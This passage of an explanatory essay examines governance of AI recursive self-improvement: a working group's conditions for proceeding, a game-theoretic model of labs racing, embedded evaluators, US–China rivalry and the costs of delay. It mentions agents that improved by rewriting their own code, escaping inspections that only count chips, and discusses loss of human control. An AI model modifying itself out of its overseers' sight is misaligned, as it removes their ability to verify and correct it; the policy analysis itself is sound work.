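The Beijing rule requires human approval but does not specify what should persuade people to give it. In October 2026, a working group tried to fill this gap at an event held by FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the Beijing meeting. Conitzer, who took part, writes that the group had to list specific, achievable conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One person declined to join because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others were also sceptical, but after two sessions they had a spreadsheet with a great many conditions.

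People who proposed requiring human approval first had to define recursive self-improvement. If the term includes a process in which AI speeds up some steps and people do the rest, recursive self-improvement has already begun. If it means that AI does everything except obtain hardware, or everything except approve the next step, people would still be formally in charge. Approval would come at a different point under each definition.

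Conitzer thinks the deeper disagreement was about which of his three levels of outcome to expect, and the conditions support his view. Someone who expects the third level, where people cannot follow the AI's thinking, would find little reassurance in better cybersecurity and would first want to understand how to align such an AI. The group assumed that several conditions would have to hold at once. But a list long enough to satisfy everyone might be impossible to meet, and it would then amount to a ban, which is presumably what the man who declined wanted.

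This is one participant's account of one group, at an event where hardly anyone wanted self-improvement to go ahead. A group that included people from companies built around self-improvement would probably have agreed on even less. Conitzer wants a clearer way of thinking about the possible outcomes before anyone proceeds. That is also a condition, but it would be hard to tell when anyone had met it.

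### Two players and a button

Even people who agreed that the conditions were unmet might go ahead for fear that somebody else would. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in this position. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. Conitzer analyzed a simple game to check whether the description fits.

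Two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start a process of recursive self-improvement. A player gains 1 by starting, but each process does expected damage r to each player. The damage from two processes may add up, or the second may add none, for example because the first would already destroy everything the second could.

| | If the damage adds up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
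| Both proceed | 1 − 2r each | 1 − r each |
| One proceeds | 1 − r for that player, −r for the other | 1 − r for that player, −r for the other |
| Neither proceeds | 0 each | 0 each |

If damage adds up and r is 3/4, a player who proceeds gains 1 and adds 3/4 to its own losses, for a net gain of 1/4 whatever the other player does. Both therefore proceed and end up with −1/2 each, when they could have had 0 by holding back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a player who is certain that the other will hold back still gains by proceeding. A penalty could solve it. If inspectors caught half of all violations, a penalty greater than 1/2 would, on average, outweigh the gain from proceeding.

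With r at 3/2, proceeding leaves a player worse off by 1/2, again whatever the other does, so each would hold back out of self-interest, even without a treaty. With r at 1/4, both proceed and both are better off for it. The Prisoner's Dilemma exists only when r is between 1/2 and 1, so calling the AI race one assumes that the risk falls in that range.

The result changes if the damage is the same whether one player proceeds or both do. With r at 3/2, a player whose rival holds back should hold back too, since that yields 0 and proceeding yields −1/2. But if the rival proceeds, holding back yields −3/2 and proceeding yields −1/2, so the player should proceed. There are therefore two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both proceed. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't,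 but if one burns candles every night, the other may as well enjoy some too. He suggests that people could end up both burning candles out of habit, having started with candles too small to matter.

What the players need here is assurance. If p is the probability that the other player holds back, holding back is worth −r(1 − p) on average and proceeding is worth 1 − r, so a player should hold back when

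p > 1/r

The players need less trust in each other when the process is more dangerous. When r is 3/2, each player must be more than two-thirds sure of the other, but when r is 10, one-tenth is enough.

This is encouraging only if both players agree on how great the danger is. If one believes that r is 3/2 and the other that it is 1/4, the second will proceed regardless, and the first, knowing this, does better by proceeding too. Better inspections would not help, because the first player's prediction about the second is correct. Evidence about the risk might help, which is one reason the working group's failure to agree on what would happen matters beyond the group.

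Conitzer thinks the real situation is probably somewhere between the two versions of the game. He admits that real companies have no single button to press, but says people could create one by defining a red line so clearly that everyone would know when somebody had crossed it.

### Verification, rivals and delay

Even a clear rule would not be enough if nobody could detect violations. Outsiders have some chance of noticing large training runs, which need a lot of chips and electricity, but the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting their own code, with no training. The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid anyone to modify a covered system during the pause, but an inspector who only counted chips would not detect a change like this.

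Embedded evaluators are the main answer to this. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and six METR researchers have had such access to Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico. Evaluators can't watch 30,000 agents, but they could pick a sample of changes and ask who approved each one and on what evidence. thezvi says that companies have given evaluators somewhat less access than promised, to protect trade secrets. Inspections can miss a good deal and still be useful, because in the assurance version of the game they need only raise p above 1/r. Nobody has yet arranged anything similar between the United States and China.

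China is also the usual example of a rival that would not slow down. Axios reports that Chinese models are closing the gap, while Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers China too far behind for America to lose its lead by slowing down. He also reports that Trump rejected the idea and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei made that interpretation more plausible by combining his plan with limits on the chips China can buy. Those limits may protect the American lead during a slowdown, but they also give Beijing less reason to join one.

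There is some sign of shared concern. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a warning from TC260, China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity, that recursive self-improvement may exceed "human anticipation and control". In terms of the game, this suggests that at least some Chinese officials do not think r is small, though it falls far short of a promise to stop.

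The United States could set domestic rules without waiting for China, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start. AI companies can't easily coordinate a pause by themselves. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer should pause the relevant work and notify the others, who would pause too. But competitors who agree to hold back a product could be breaking antitrust law, so they would probably need the government's permission.

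Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, doubts that AI companies should be trusted to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slower one. Amodei may still be right, but his company's lead is a reason for somebody else to set the pace, and he agrees that self-regulation is not enough. The Beijing statement does not specify whether "human approval" would come from an engineer whose employer profits from the decision or from an official who answers to the public.

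Delay also has drawbacks. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and if AI speeds up medicine, every month of delay will mean that some people die who would have lived. Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to AI, so a lot of money is also at stake. And some experts see no emergency that would justify delay. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he does not "really see the cause for concern".

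Amodei replies that a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too simple to reveal much about dangerous AI, but that researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, objects that slowing down is not enough and that the law must ban AI too powerful for people to control. If he is right that nobody could control such AI, a 90-day wait would only delay the loss of control.

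How much a delay achieves depends partly on what ends it. Anthropic's 14-day wait ends on a set date, regardless of what anyone has learned. The company has also postponed training its next model from November until January, and NTV reports that it will wait longer if its security and alignment work has not reached the level it wants by then. The second delay ends only when a condition is met, but for now Anthropic both sets the condition and decides whether it has been met.
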